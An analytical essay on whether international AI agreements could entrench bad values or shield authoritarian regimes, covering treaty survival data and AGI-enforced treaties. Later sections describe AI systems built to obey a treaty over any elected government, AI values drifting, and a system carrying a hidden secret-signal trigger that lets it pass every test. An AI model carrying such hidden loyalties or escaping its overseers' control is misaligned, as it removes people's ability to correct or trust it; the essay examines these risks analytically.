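# Could international cooperation on AI and other technologies entrench bad values or relieve authoritarian regimes of pressure?

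## The objection and the kinds of cooperation it concerns

International cooperation on dangerous technology ranges from hotlines between capitals to treaties that ban a whole class of weapon. Governments and researchers now discuss it for artificial intelligence (AI) because the harms they fear most would cross borders, such as a war between powers racing for the lead or an AI system that escapes its makers' control. An old objection is that agreements among powerful states could entrench harmful values for a very long time and relieve pressure on authoritarian governments.

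To illustrate the critics' objection, suppose the United States and China sign a treaty that halts the training of the most capable AI systems. The treaty makes both countries safer, but in return China's leaders want and get a sovereignty guarantee, a promise that no party will attack or undermine another party's rule at home. The Communist Party no longer has to fear that an American lead in AI will leave it helpless, so it has one less reason to loosen its control over companies and universities. A century later, inspectors still enforce the treaty, and the guarantee still protects a government that the Chinese public might otherwise have changed long before.

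### Two arguments in one

Critics usually present this as a single worry. It contains two arguments, which rest on different premises and need different evidence. Call one of them the entrenchment argument:

1. Governments that make an agreement write their own values into it.
2. Some of those values are bad, or people would come to think them bad if they had longer to reflect.
3. The agreement lasts, because the parties give it the means to resist change.
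4. While it lasts, nobody with other values is strong enough to replace it.
5. So the agreement keeps in force bad values that would otherwise have given way.

The other is the relief argument:

1. Authoritarian governments feel pressure to reform, from rival states, from foreign critics and from their own people.
2. On balance this pressure moves them toward democracy.
3. Cooperation weakens the pressure.
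4. Nothing else that cooperation brings, such as trade or a lower fear of war, pushes toward democracy as hard.
5. So cooperation keeps in power authoritarian governments that would otherwise have reformed or fallen.

A person can accept either the worry about entrenching bad values or the worry about relieving authoritarian regimes of pressure without accepting both. Cooperation can entrench bad values even when every participant is a democracy. If the leading democracies of 1900 had signed a permanent charter for the world, it would probably have included colonial rule. Cooperation can also relieve pressure on an authoritarian regime without a lasting agreement, since a summit and the quiet end of some sanctions might be enough.

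The entrenchment argument depends largely on cooperation lasting. States leave treaties or let them lapse, and a bad value that lapses with its treaty does limited harm. The relief argument rests on the doubtful premise that outside pressure pushes authoritarian regimes toward democracy. A government that fears a rival copies whatever it thinks will win, which may not be elections. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), a long study of whether AI could make institutions permanent, recounts how Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated. After a US fleet arrived in 1853, the government responded to the outside pressure by taking up firearms again.

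### Lock-in, authoritarian regimes and pressure

"Lock-in" can mean little more than "hard to change", but Finnveden and colleagues define it by probability. A feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. Human extinction is an example. The probabilities are those an extremely well-informed observer would assign, someone who had watched millions of civilisations like ours, so lock-in could happen without anyone alive noticing.

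Value lock-in is lock-in of the values of those with power. After it happens, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than they might have adopted before, and they are very unlikely to adopt any others. The study uses the term only for cases that last at least millions of years, though they need not last forever.

The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier defined lock-in in *The Precipice* (2020) by whether anyone could still change key aspects of a civilisation. Finnveden and colleagues avoid his definition because it requires saying who has which options, which is hard when, for example, an AI system built to dislike a certain change may be able to make it but never will. They admit that their own definition treats a rash decision to freeze today's opinions in the same way as the settled view of a society that has reflected for ages and would still listen to a good argument,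 although only the rash decision is plainly bad. Some lock-in might even be welcome, such as that of basic human rights or of a rule that stops others from locking in something worse.

By this standard, no treaty has come close to value lock-in. A treaty that keeps a bad rule in force for eighty years entrenches it and does real harm, but people can still correct it afterwards. A critic who goes from warning of entrenchment to warning of lock-in needs to explain why the agreement would be so much more durable than earlier ones.

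An authoritarian regime is a government that its people cannot remove through free and fair elections. According to the social-impact careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the research institute V-Dem classes about half of the world's countries as autocracies and a fifth as closed autocracies, where citizens do not vote for their leaders or legislators. Totalitarian regimes, which enforce the complete subservience of the whole population, are a narrower group. Much of the writing on permanent tyranny concerns totalitarian regimes, so its estimates do not apply to ordinary autocracies.

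Three kinds of pressure bear on such regimes:

- *Pressure from rivalry* is the push to reform that a state feels because it may fall behind or lose to another state.
- *Deliberate pressure* consists of sanctions, conditions on aid or trade, and public criticism, all meant to change how a government rules.
- *Pressure from within* comes from a ruler's need for the work, taxes, obedience or consent of the population and the officials. A general who refuses to fire on a crowd exerts it.

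Cooperation affects sanctions, rivalry between states and domestic pressure differently. A government can lift sanctions in a day as part of a bargain. An agreement weakens rivalry only to the extent that it limits what states compete over. Domestic pressure is harder for a foreign government to bargain away, though foreign money or surveillance equipment could help a ruler resist it.

### From Kant to Thiel

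Immanuel Kant gave the objection its classic form in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), an essay on how states could end war for good. He preferred separate states, even at the risk of war between them, to their merger under one power, which he called a universal monarchy. He thought that laws lose force as the territory they govern grows, so the monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then fall into anarchy. He also valued rivalry, and hoped for a peace that would rest on a balance of forces in lively competition. He still favored cooperation, and proposed a league of free states that would keep the peace among its members without ruling them.

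Kant expected a universal monarchy to collapse, but his modern successors fear that it would last. The economist Bryan Caplan applied this warning to catastrophic risk in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which he quoted at length on the blog Econlib. He wrote that overblown fears of doomsday could become the rationale for a world government, and that "unification itself" might be the greater threat. He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years.

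Caplan's advice also depends on his judgement that the dangers cooperation would prevent are small. Nuclear war was the only risk in the volume that worried him, even though the volume also covered AI. He was not sure that any of the others threatened his readers' lives more than air travel does. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is much higher can agree with everything he says about totalitarianism and still want the treaty.

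Ilya Somin, a law professor, made a fuller case against world government in an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He favours free trade and a strong presumption of open borders, and does not value national sovereignty for its own sake. He describes three dangers, each more serious but less likely than the one before. Governments would stop competing for businesses and workers, so they would learn less from one another. People could no longer escape a bad government by moving to a better one. Finally, the world state could become a despotism, with no free society left to overthrow it or embarrass it by example. Somin thinks the West's example played an important part in the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, and that democratisation in Spain and Portugal probably encouraged Latin American countries to democratise.

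80,000 Hours shares part of this worry but does not reach the same conclusion. It thinks strong international institutions may be necessary to address catastrophic risks, but it fears that totalitarian actors could capture them and is unsure how to weigh these concerns. It roughly estimates the chance of stable totalitarianism over about the next century at below 1%. Caplan's 5% estimate covers a different period, so the two do not really conflict. The objection depends on how much a particular agreement would raise the risk, which neither figure measures.

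The most recent prominent version is religious. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, gave lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September and October 2025. He argued that a tyrant could win power over the world by talking constantly about catastrophe, including from AI, and offering peace and safety in exchange. This mechanism is close to Caplan's, but Thiel put more weight on stagnation, fearing that a world state would stop science to hold on to power.

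### How the objection changes with the depth of cooperation

In each of these cases, the objection is to world government. Hardly anyone in AI policy proposes one, so it matters how much of the objection still applies to more limited agreements between states.

The shallowest form of cooperation is exchanging information. Governments warn each other of accidents or compare methods of testing AI models, but each remains free to build and arm. Any party can ignore the agreement or withdraw from it. The entrenchment argument barely applies to this kind of cooperation, which leaves rivalry between governments as strong as before.

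In a restraint agreement, states limit or halt a dangerous activity, such as training the most capable AI. People have to be employed to decide what counts as dangerous and to carry out inspections, so the parties' judgements are backed by a staff and a budget. How much rivalry remains between states depends on the activity. Somin praises the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states curbed the pollution that damages the ozone layer, and he approves of the World Trade Organization. He opposes the plan for a 15% minimum tax on multinational firms, which some 140 governments have endorsed, because governments compete on taxes. A cap on AI resembles both the Montreal Protocol and the minimum tax, because it removes a hazard but also closes a field in which states hope to overtake one another. States would still compete in trade, in most of science and in how well their citizens live. The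 last of these is important if Caplan is right that seeing richer and happier societies abroad made Soviet party members lose faith in the system.

A joint project, in which several governments build advanced AI together, makes the choice of values more important, because the partners have to agree on what their shared system will and will not do. It also means that states that used to race each other now succeed or fail together. If the project reaches AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than humans, its members gain new ways to enforce an agreement. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution built on AGI could pursue its agenda for millions of years if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the power to defend itself. They claim only that this is feasible, and say little about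 whether anyone would choose it.

Both arguments are strongest under a world government, because no rival remains to invade, outperform it or take in refugees. Elections could in principle replace the lost pressure, but Somin answers that democracies fail. He imagines a democratic world government with a 1% chance of succumbing to dictatorship in any year and puts the risk over a century at 37%. With a constant yearly risk, the correct figure is about 63%, and 37% is the chance that democracy survives the century (0.99^100). The correction helps his case, but the 1% is an assumption, and the calculation ignores that countries do return to democracy after dictatorship. Somin would have to reply that they do so partly because free countries exist elsewhere, so the argument still depends on how much difference rivals and examples make.

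Critics use two arguments to extend the objection from world government to ordinary treaties. One is Somin's warning that global institutions are more likely to drift into a world state in all but name as they become more powerful and centralised. He points to federations such as the United States, Canada and Australia, where central power has tended to expand. But those federations began with a central government that could tax and raise an army. Treaty bodies usually can do neither, and some lose power over time. For example, the World Trade Organization lost its working appeals court in 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

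The other way is through technology, and it is more worrying. A treaty could be permanent without creating a world government if its parties built its terms into the AI systems that run their police and armed forces (an AGI-enforced treaty). The parties would not need to decide on permanence at the outset. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a group could secure a few decades of stability first and extend it later. Extending it could be easy because some of the measures involved, such as central enforcement of international agreements, take most of their resources to set up.

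The relief argument follows this scale much less closely, because relief depends more on an agreement's terms than on its depth. A modest agreement that includes a sovereignty guarantee or an end to sanctions can give an authoritarian government what it most wants, while a demanding treaty on ozone gives it neither.

### Cooperation on AI in late 2026

Cooperation between the two leading AI powers remains limited. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Beijing's account also includes a channel for communication about AI incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models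 before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI that always remains under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that AI must not launch major military operations without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The AsiaOne article doesn't mention a working session of the dialogue.

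The rivalry between the US and China has continued despite these efforts. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected at most a mechanism for incident notification, with no technological cooperation or comprehensive governance. The technology analyst Paul Triolo said that even this would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for alerts. Cooperation through the United Nations includes more countries but is similarly limited. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither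 can bind a state. The US and China have no agreement to restrain AI training and no joint project.

A document from the same week gives the relief argument better support, though it never mentions AI. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin signed off on a short declaration in Shenzhen, which Washington published as the White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). One of the four points in Xinhua's text, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), reaffirms that a nuclear war must never be fought. Another describes state consent and the immunity of state officials as "of paramount importance" and says the International Criminal Court should not abuse its jurisdiction. The court had issued an arrest warrant for Putin more than three years earlier. In The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*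 (2026), Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, judged that Putin had gained credibility and an escape from "pariah status". Putin conceded that the declaration would force nobody to comply, and it lifted no sanctions. The relief was therefore small and concerned standing more than money or security. Still, it came from cooperation at the very bottom of the scale, with no treaty, inspectors or limit on any weapon.

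## How an agreement could become permanent

### How long agreements have lasted

An agreement can entrench bad values only if it lasts, and many do not. Of the 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39%) were defunct by 2015. The count covers only bodies with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. An organisation counts as defunct if its members dissolved, merged or replaced it, its founding treaty expired, or it showed no activity for ten years. The defunct organisations had lasted 23 years on average, and about half ended within 20 years.

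Cooperation itself ends somewhat less often than the 39% suggests. Members replaced 61 of the dead organisations with successors, as they replaced the League of Nations with the United Nations, and merged another 40 into other bodies. They dissolved, abandoned or let expire only about 110, a fifth of all the organisations in the count, and just four of those expired. A successor can still entrench values by keeping the old organisation's rules under another name. But the count treats a renamed organisation as the same one, so most successors did differ in membership or mandate.

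Whether an agreement becomes permanent depends on the chance that it ends in any given year. At Somin's constant 1%, an agreement has a 37% chance of lasting a century. The oldest organisations did slightly better. Of the 24 that states founded before 1900, 11 were still operating in 2015, which is consistent with a constant risk of roughly 0.6% a year.

The actual risk of an organisation ending varies widely from decade to decade. About 5% of existing organisations ended during the 1980s, and at that rate 60% would survive a century. In the 1940s 29% ended, and at that rate only about 3% would survive a century. *What Kills International Organizations?*, a statistical and historical study covering 1815 to 2016, likewise identifies outside shocks as a leading reason that organisations end. Anyone who wanted to make an agreement permanent would have to protect it mainly against wars and upheavals.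 Slow decay is less of a threat, because organisations become less likely to end once they have survived their first few decades.

An AI treaty between a few great powers would resemble the organisations that died most often. Global organisations outlived regional ones, and European organisations were about seven times as likely to end as global ones. Technical bodies such as the Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, tended to survive. Security organisations had the worst survival record, at least if replacement by a successor counts as survival. But an AI treaty would be prominent, and prominence seems to help organisations survive. *The Death of Major International Organizations* finds that major organisations have died at a considerably lower rate than minor ones, with only 21 deaths identified since 1815.

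Large organisations can also survive the loss of a member. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* reports, using data on withdrawals from 1815 to 2014, that one departure often has no effect on how long an organisation lasts, while several departures make it more likely to end. When the dominant state in a region leaves, the remaining members sometimes reform the organisation and make it stronger. A treaty between the United States and China, however, would end if either of them left.

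Some international organisations survive without doing their job. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) examined 70 organisations that states had set up to promote free trade among their members, from 1948 to 2013. Gray classed an organisation as dead in any year when a standard yearbook showed it as inactive or did not list it. For the others, she predicted how much the members would trade from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and any shared border, language or colonial past. She called an organisation a zombie if its members kept meeting but traded less than predicted. About 52% of the sample were alive, nearly 38% were zombies and around 10% were dead.

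The test is rough, since a quarrel between two governments can keep trade low even if the secretariat works well. It still matters here, because a treaty doesn't constrain anyone if nobody applies it. An organization that survives may also have changed its purpose. West African states founded their economic community, ECOWAS, in 1975 to integrate their economies and achieved little, but from 1990 they turned it into an effective peacekeeping body. In a newer policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray treats change as a separate condition, alongside life, stagnation, and decline or death.

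Formal exits from treaties are rare. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* counted 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010, but only 572 cases of one state leaving while others stayed. Schmidt then took the first exit from each of 222 treaties and compared how fellow members and outsiders treated the departing state before and afterwards. Fellow members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with it over the next seven years, while outsiders showed no similar reaction. The effect was larger for exits that drew more attention or harmed the others more. Even so, an average penalty of 7.9% is too small to explain why states so seldom leave. More likely, most treaties still suit their members or require little of them.

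The law does not keep states in treaties either. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that a state may not leave a treaty that lacks an exit clause, but the legal scholar Helfer (2005) lists governments that left such agreements anyway. Indonesia quit the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and eight of its allies had earlier quit the World Health Organization. All the states on his list rejoined within a few years and accepted the official fiction that they had only paused their participation. Helfer suggests that barring states from leaving may be a poor way to promote cooperation, because they will promise more if they know they can leave.

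### Privileges that outlast the power behind them

An agreement can preserve an early distribution of power without any special means of enforcement. The United Nations Charter of 1945 gave permanent seats and a veto on the Security Council to the United States, the Soviet Union, China, Britain and France. Two-thirds of the member states, including all five of these, must ratify any amendment, so none of the five can lose its veto without its consent. The United Nations has since grown from 51 member states to 193, and many of the new members were colonies in 1945. An amendment that took effect in 1965 added seats to the council, but none with a veto.

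The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the same five countries a second privilege. It recognises only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, and its other members promise not to acquire such weapons. In return, all the parties promise to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. The treaty came into force in 1970 for 25 years, after which a conference would decide whether to extend it for fixed periods or indefinitely. In May 1995 the conference extended it indefinitely, without a vote. States without nuclear weapons thereby gave up the threat of letting the treaty lapse if the five failed to disarm.

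The nuclear case is the more instructive of the two for AI. Governments accepted an unequal arrangement partly because it was temporary, then made it permanent a generation later, when letting it lapse looked dangerous. The same could happen with a restraint agreement on AI. Its first parties might reserve the most capable systems for themselves for 20 years while researchers work on safety. When that period ends, almost everyone may prefer renewal to an uncontrolled race, even those who resent the terms.

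Neither arrangement fully controls what states actually do, however. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. The veto can stop other states from amending the Charter or passing a resolution, but it does not stop them from acting without the council. Both privileges have survived legally for decades, but people have kept the ability to defy them, and AGI might take that ability away.

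### How AGI could bring the yearly risk close to zero

Removing a single cause of change may do little to entrench a regime. Caplan argued that succession, the handover from one leader to the next, was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But *AGI and Lock-in* also cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicating that eliminating ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer, because other things would remove them first. AGI is a more serious concern than longer lifespans because it could weaken several causes of change at once.

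Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how events this century could shape the far future, describes a procedure for making a constitution permanent and extends it to treaties. Suppose the United States and China want a permanent treaty that limits AI training and guarantees each government's rule at home.

The founders of an AGI-enforced treaty would first have to preserve what it means. Later officials have only the text of an ordinary treaty, and they interpret it in light of their own interests. The founders could instead train an AGI to understand the terms, and spend months discussing with it how they apply in hard cases. Copies of that AGI would still be available to question long after the founders had died. Forethought compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme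 Court.

Digital storage makes such copies very durable. Suppose that each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of damage before the next inspection, and that engineers restore the data by majority vote. With three copies, the chance that most are wrong is about 0.03%. With five it is about 0.001%, and it keeps falling exponentially with each added copy. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so the parties would keep them on different continents, where a single fire could not destroy them all.

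Even if the original AGI is stored perfectly, the AI systems that apply the treaty have to keep learning about a changing world, and what they learn might change their goals. The parties would therefore check later systems against the original. For an important decision, they could start several fresh copies of the original AGI, brief each one differently, and let them argue about the right answer. They could frequently reset systems that do routine work to a tested state. If a job requires long experience, as research does, other systems with less exposure to the same material could supervise the work and approve each result.

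The next step is to enforce the treaty with AGI. Governments have always depended on soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order or join a coup. Under this treaty, AI systems would do their work in both countries, and the systems' makers would design them to obey the treaty before any president or party leader. The systems would also watch for attempts to build forces loyal to anyone else. A later American government could not leave the treaty as Indonesia left the United Nations, because its own army would not help it do so. The treaty would stay in force even if the public had elected a president who campaigned on withdrawal.

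Finally, each country would have to verify that all of the other's military and police systems obey the treaty. If inspectors could understand an AI system's goals by examining its internal workings, a government could confirm that its rival's army would obey the treaty, which no government can do with human generals.

Such a treaty could appeal even to governments that don't care whether it is permanent. States sometimes arm or fight at great cost when both sides would prefer a compromise, because neither trusts the other to keep a bargain after growing stronger. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could jointly design AI systems that represent a compromise between their interests, and give those systems the military power to enforce it. The technology that makes the treaty hard to escape would also make it credible, which might persuade states to sign. This runs counter to Helfer's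 point that states make deeper promises when they have a way out, but only for governments that fear betrayal by the other side more than they fear changing their own minds.

For an even chance of lasting a million years, an agreement would need a yearly risk of ending of about one in 1.4 million. Even natural disasters matter at that level. Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 this century, or one in a million a year. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a prepared civilisation run by AI could survive most such disasters, because it would not depend on crops and could store energy for the years when dust blocked the sun.

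A treaty can do great harm without coming close to value lock-in. If its yearly risk of ending were 0.01%, a hundredth of Somin's figure, it would have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, which is still far short of lock-in.

### Lock-in escape velocity

Forethought describes a world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of holding power for 10 years, but no longer. They use that time to secure another 20 years, and then use those 20 to secure 40. If each period lets them make the next one longer and safe enough, their temporary hold on power becomes permanent. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with the speed a rocket needs to leave a planet for good.

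Whether leaders keep power forever depends on how quickly their risk of losing it falls. Suppose they have a 10% chance of losing power in the first term and the chance halves each term after that, to 5%, 2.5% and so on. Their chance of never losing it is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, or about 81%. If the risk instead stays at 10% in every term, the product shrinks towards zero and they are certain to lose power eventually.

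"Eventually" can be a very long time, though, because the terms also get longer. The table gives the chance that the leaders still hold power, under three assumptions.

| Time since the start | 10-year terms, 10% risk in each | Doubling terms, 10% risk in each | Doubling terms, risk halves each term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 years | 21% | 66% | 82% |
| 1,270 years | about 1 in 650,000 | 48% | 81% |
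| 1.3 million years | practically zero | 17% | 81% |

In the middle case, the leaders are sure to fall eventually, but they have a one in six chance of lasting more than a million years, because each term is twice as long as the one before and carries the same risk. This result depends on a government being able to keep doubling the period it controls without increasing the risk per term. No government in history has done that for long, and the assumption is plausible only if something like the AGI-based methods above becomes available along the way.

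What gets locked in can also change over time. Leaders might begin by securing only their own position and add particular laws later, or the world might commit to a few minimal moral norms that later become much more thorough. Finnveden and colleagues add that a group could settle its values over hundreds of years, so no single decision would mark the moment of lock-in. This makes it hard to permit modest agreements and object only to permanent ones.

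A treaty between rivals, however, would find it much harder to get through its first terms than a world government would. Leaders who already control everything can spend ten years strengthening their position, while rivals may spend those years preparing to break the treaty, each knowing that the other may be doing the same. In its early decades, the treaty would resemble ordinary security organisations, which are often short-lived. It could realistically reach escape velocity once its parties had given up the power to defy it, but they might never agree to that.

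### Competition, drift and hidden loyalties

The economist Robin Hanson objected to lock-in, arguing that societies would go on competing. *Weak point in "most important century"*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, summarises the objection and accepts much of it. Technology could remove ageing, generational change, disorder and natural disasters as sources of change. But a government with total control at home can still be attacked from outside, and advanced technology does not obviously remove that threat, which could keep the world changing indefinitely.

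Karnofsky replied that competition might still end. The first developer of sufficiently advanced AI could, within months, gain a lead equivalent to centuries of science. The great powers could divide the galaxy among themselves and promise not to encroach on one another, or settlements in space could prove much easier to defend than to attack. A large enough lead in AI would make one power dominant without a treaty. Dividing the galaxy would itself be a treaty, so it cannot show that treaties survive competition. The argument about defense is the strongest, because an advantage for defenders would protect an agreement even among parties who distrust each other. But as Forethought acknowledges, earlier defensive advantages, such as castles and trench warfare, lasted only until attackers found ways to overcome them.

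Hanson's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that a treaty covering only some of the world's powers could last for millions of years. But the treaty might be replaced by unrestrained competition. On Karnofsky's reading, Hanson expects that populations would then grow until all beings had to work for nearly their whole existence to survive. That outcome would also be predictable and hard to reverse, and many people would think it worse than a mediocre treaty.

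Karnofsky also argues that lock-in becomes more likely over time, because a society has to keep rejecting it, and choosing it for even a few years may remove the chance to reconsider. If the chance of entering a permanent state were 0.1% each year, it would reach 63% over a thousand years. Like Somin's argument, this one is weakened by assuming that the risk never falls. A society that understood the danger could take steps to preserve its ability to change, and Karnofsky includes deliberately protected freedom among the possible outcomes. He says he is far from confident in his thinking on the whole subject.

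Another objection is that the AI systems' values might drift. Engineers may be unable to store an AGI's goals separately from its other knowledge, and human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions. The goals also have to refer to concepts whose meaning can change. For example, a treaty that limits "training" might become unclear once AI systems learn in ways its drafters never imagined, and even a perfect copy of the original AI system would be as unsure as anyone about what the drafters meant.

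Voting among many systems removes random drift, but it fails when all of them make the same mistake. Finnveden and colleagues propose having fresh copies of the original system question the more experienced copies and raise the alarm if they hear something they would never have accepted. If a particular argument or discovery keeps causing trouble, the institution could keep its systems away from it. An extremely cautious institution could halt philosophy, or technological progress in general. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to, but admit they cannot identify and exclude every possible source.

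This reply is better at showing that a permanent agreement is possible than that one is likely. Governments that signed a treaty to gain safety and wealth would have little reason to accept stagnation to protect its wording. They might accept it if they had already lost control of the systems that enforce the treaty. The reply is also disturbing for anyone worried about entrenchment, because the surest way to preserve the treaty's values would be to stop everyone from discovering their flaws.

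All of this assumes that people can give an AGI the goals they choose. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved this alignment problem, but expect that a dominant institution could solve an easier version. It could use AI at about human level and slow, expensive methods, because it could forbid faster rivals. Competing states bound by a treaty could do the same only if the treaty also restrained everyone else. If alignment fails, AI systems with goals that nobody chose would probably control the world, which would also be a kind of lock-in.

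Verification is probably the hardest problem if the agreement is a treaty rather than a single institution. Testers can simulate a crisis and see what an AI system does, but they cannot simulate every situation. Its designers could make it obey the treaty until it receives a secret signal, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone else to factorise. The testers could not produce the signal, so the system would pass every test. Finnveden and colleagues discuss this danger for an institution that examines its own systems. The danger is greater between two states, because the government that built the system has both the opportunity and a motive to hide such a signal in it.

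Forethought thinks that future progress in interpretability, the study of how AI systems compute their answers, would in principle let inspectors look for the hidden loyalty in the system's internal workings. The two governments could also build the enforcement systems together from the beginning, so that neither had to trust the other's code. But they would still need to know that no secret AI systems existed outside the agreement. Each would have to open its most sensitive military sites to the rival it fears before it could be sure that the treaty would hold. Even a successful joint system would bring a new danger from cyberattacks, which Finnveden and colleagues see as the main uncertainty in an institution's defences. An attack that would do limited damage in a decentralised world might bring down one with a single enforcement system.

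## Whose values governments write into agreements

A government signs a treaty only if it expects to do better with the agreement than without it. In judging this, it weighs both the welfare of its population and its own chances of staying in office. Elected leaders who neglect the population may lose the next election. Authoritarian leaders have more freedom to sign a treaty that most of their citizens would reject, or to refuse one that most would welcome.

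Suppose American and Chinese negotiators are drafting a restraint agreement with five proposed clauses: a cap on AI training, inspections of data centres, protection for engineers who tell journalists about secret training runs, a ban on using AI to spy on political opponents, and a sovereignty guarantee. China would almost certainly refuse to protect the engineers, since the Communist Party does not tolerate a free press. It would also refuse the ban on spying, and American intelligence agencies might not fight hard for it. That would leave the cap, the inspections and the sovereignty guarantee. Neither side set out to favour authoritarian rule, but the clauses that protect people from their own governments are the easiest to lose. The Shenzhen declaration of November 2026 fits this pattern, since Trump, Xi and Putin agreed on avoiding nuclear war and on the immunity of state officials.

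Governments sometimes promise to respect rights. The Soviet Union ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1973 and went on imprisoning dissidents. A government risks little by making such promises when nobody can enforce them. If AGI enforced a treaty, a government that expected every clause to bind it would reject promises it might once have signed and ignored, so better enforcement could lead to a treaty with fewer rights in it.

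### Trading restraint for sovereignty

The philosopher William MacAskill describes an exchange of this kind in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He wants to slow down a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that governments cannot keep pace. A country with a secure lead could slow down without being overtaken. The United States might build such a lead alone, by imposing export controls and attracting Chinese researchers. Or China might agree to let the United States go first.

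China would then give up racing and let the United States verify this by tracking its AI chips or researchers. In return, the United States would promise to share the power and wealth that superintelligence brings and to protect China's national sovereignty. China's leaders would avoid the risk that the United States wins the race and ends up "deconstructing the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. The United States would gain time to develop dangerous systems carefully, which would also make China safer. MacAskill admits that this is "a hard ask".

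He argues that 80% of a very large pie is much better for the United States than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. Both options give the same amount on average, so his argument holds only if the last slices are worth less than the first. If the value of a share grows with its square root, for example, a certain 80% is worth 0.89 and the gamble only 0.80. China would gain even more from certainty, because a certain 20% is worth 0.45 on the same scale and a 20% chance of everything only 0.20. A leader who wanted supremacy for its own sake would still prefer to gamble.

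This calculation treats each country as a single person. China's leaders would lose almost everything if the United States dismantled their party, while most Chinese citizens would not. The leaders might therefore accept 10% of the pie instead of 20% in exchange for a firmer guarantee that the United States would leave the Party alone, and their citizens would bear the loss. American negotiators would be tempted to agree, because they would give up less by making that promise than by conceding the other 10%.

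A lot also depends on what "national sovereignty" means, which MacAskill's short sketch doesn't specify. It could be a promise only that no foreign power will invade China or overthrow its government, which would leave the Chinese public free to change that government themselves. China's leaders would probably ask for more, such as an end to American support for exiled critics and for software that gets around censorship. Either promise would remove a reason for war, but the broader one would also cut off outside help to people who want reform.

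China would have to trust the promise just when superintelligence had made the United States too strong to punish for breaking it. Chinese leaders would want a guarantee that no later president could revoke, so this clause may well be made permanent. MacAskill himself favours explicitly temporary commitments. He also fears that a single dominant country could become autocratic even if it starts as a democracy, because its rulers would no longer need human workers or soldiers.

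### Agreements that mention no values

Some people doubt that rival powers could entrench any values. They argue that the United States, China and Russia disagree so deeply about how to govern that they can agree only on avoiding catastrophe. A treaty that only prevents extinction, in their view, leaves every other question open.

That is roughly true of dangers that bring little advantage to anyone. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, contains no rules about how people should live. But advanced AI is a source of power as well as a danger, so a limit on it always affects which countries are strong, even if the treaty doesn't mention values. Suppose one country has three times as many advanced chips as its rival. A treaty that stops both from adding more would preserve that advantage, while one that sets the same ceiling for both would remove it.

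An agreement to ban certain AI systems would also give governments more power within their own countries. To show that nobody is training a forbidden system, a government has to know where the advanced chips are and who is using them. It can then decide which companies and universities get access to the chips, and an authoritarian government can use the same records to keep powerful AI away from its critics.

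A thin agreement can therefore leave moral questions open in its text while determining who will be strong enough to settle them later. This falls well short of value lock-in unless the agreement is also permanent. Refusing to sign doesn't guarantee that power stays evenly spread either, because the winner of a race may gain most of it.

Even a treaty meant only to prevent catastrophe has to define "catastrophe". A government that regards its own fall as a catastrophe may want the treaty to cover AI systems that spread dissent. Negotiators would then be arguing about free speech, although they had agreed to discuss only survival.

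### Compromise among moral views

A more hopeful possibility is that people with different values can trade, each conceding what matters less to them. Toby Ord called this "moral trade" in a 2015 paper. In one of his examples, a person who cares about global poverty agrees to become a vegetarian if a vegetarian friend gives money to the poor. Both think the world has improved, though neither has changed the other's mind.

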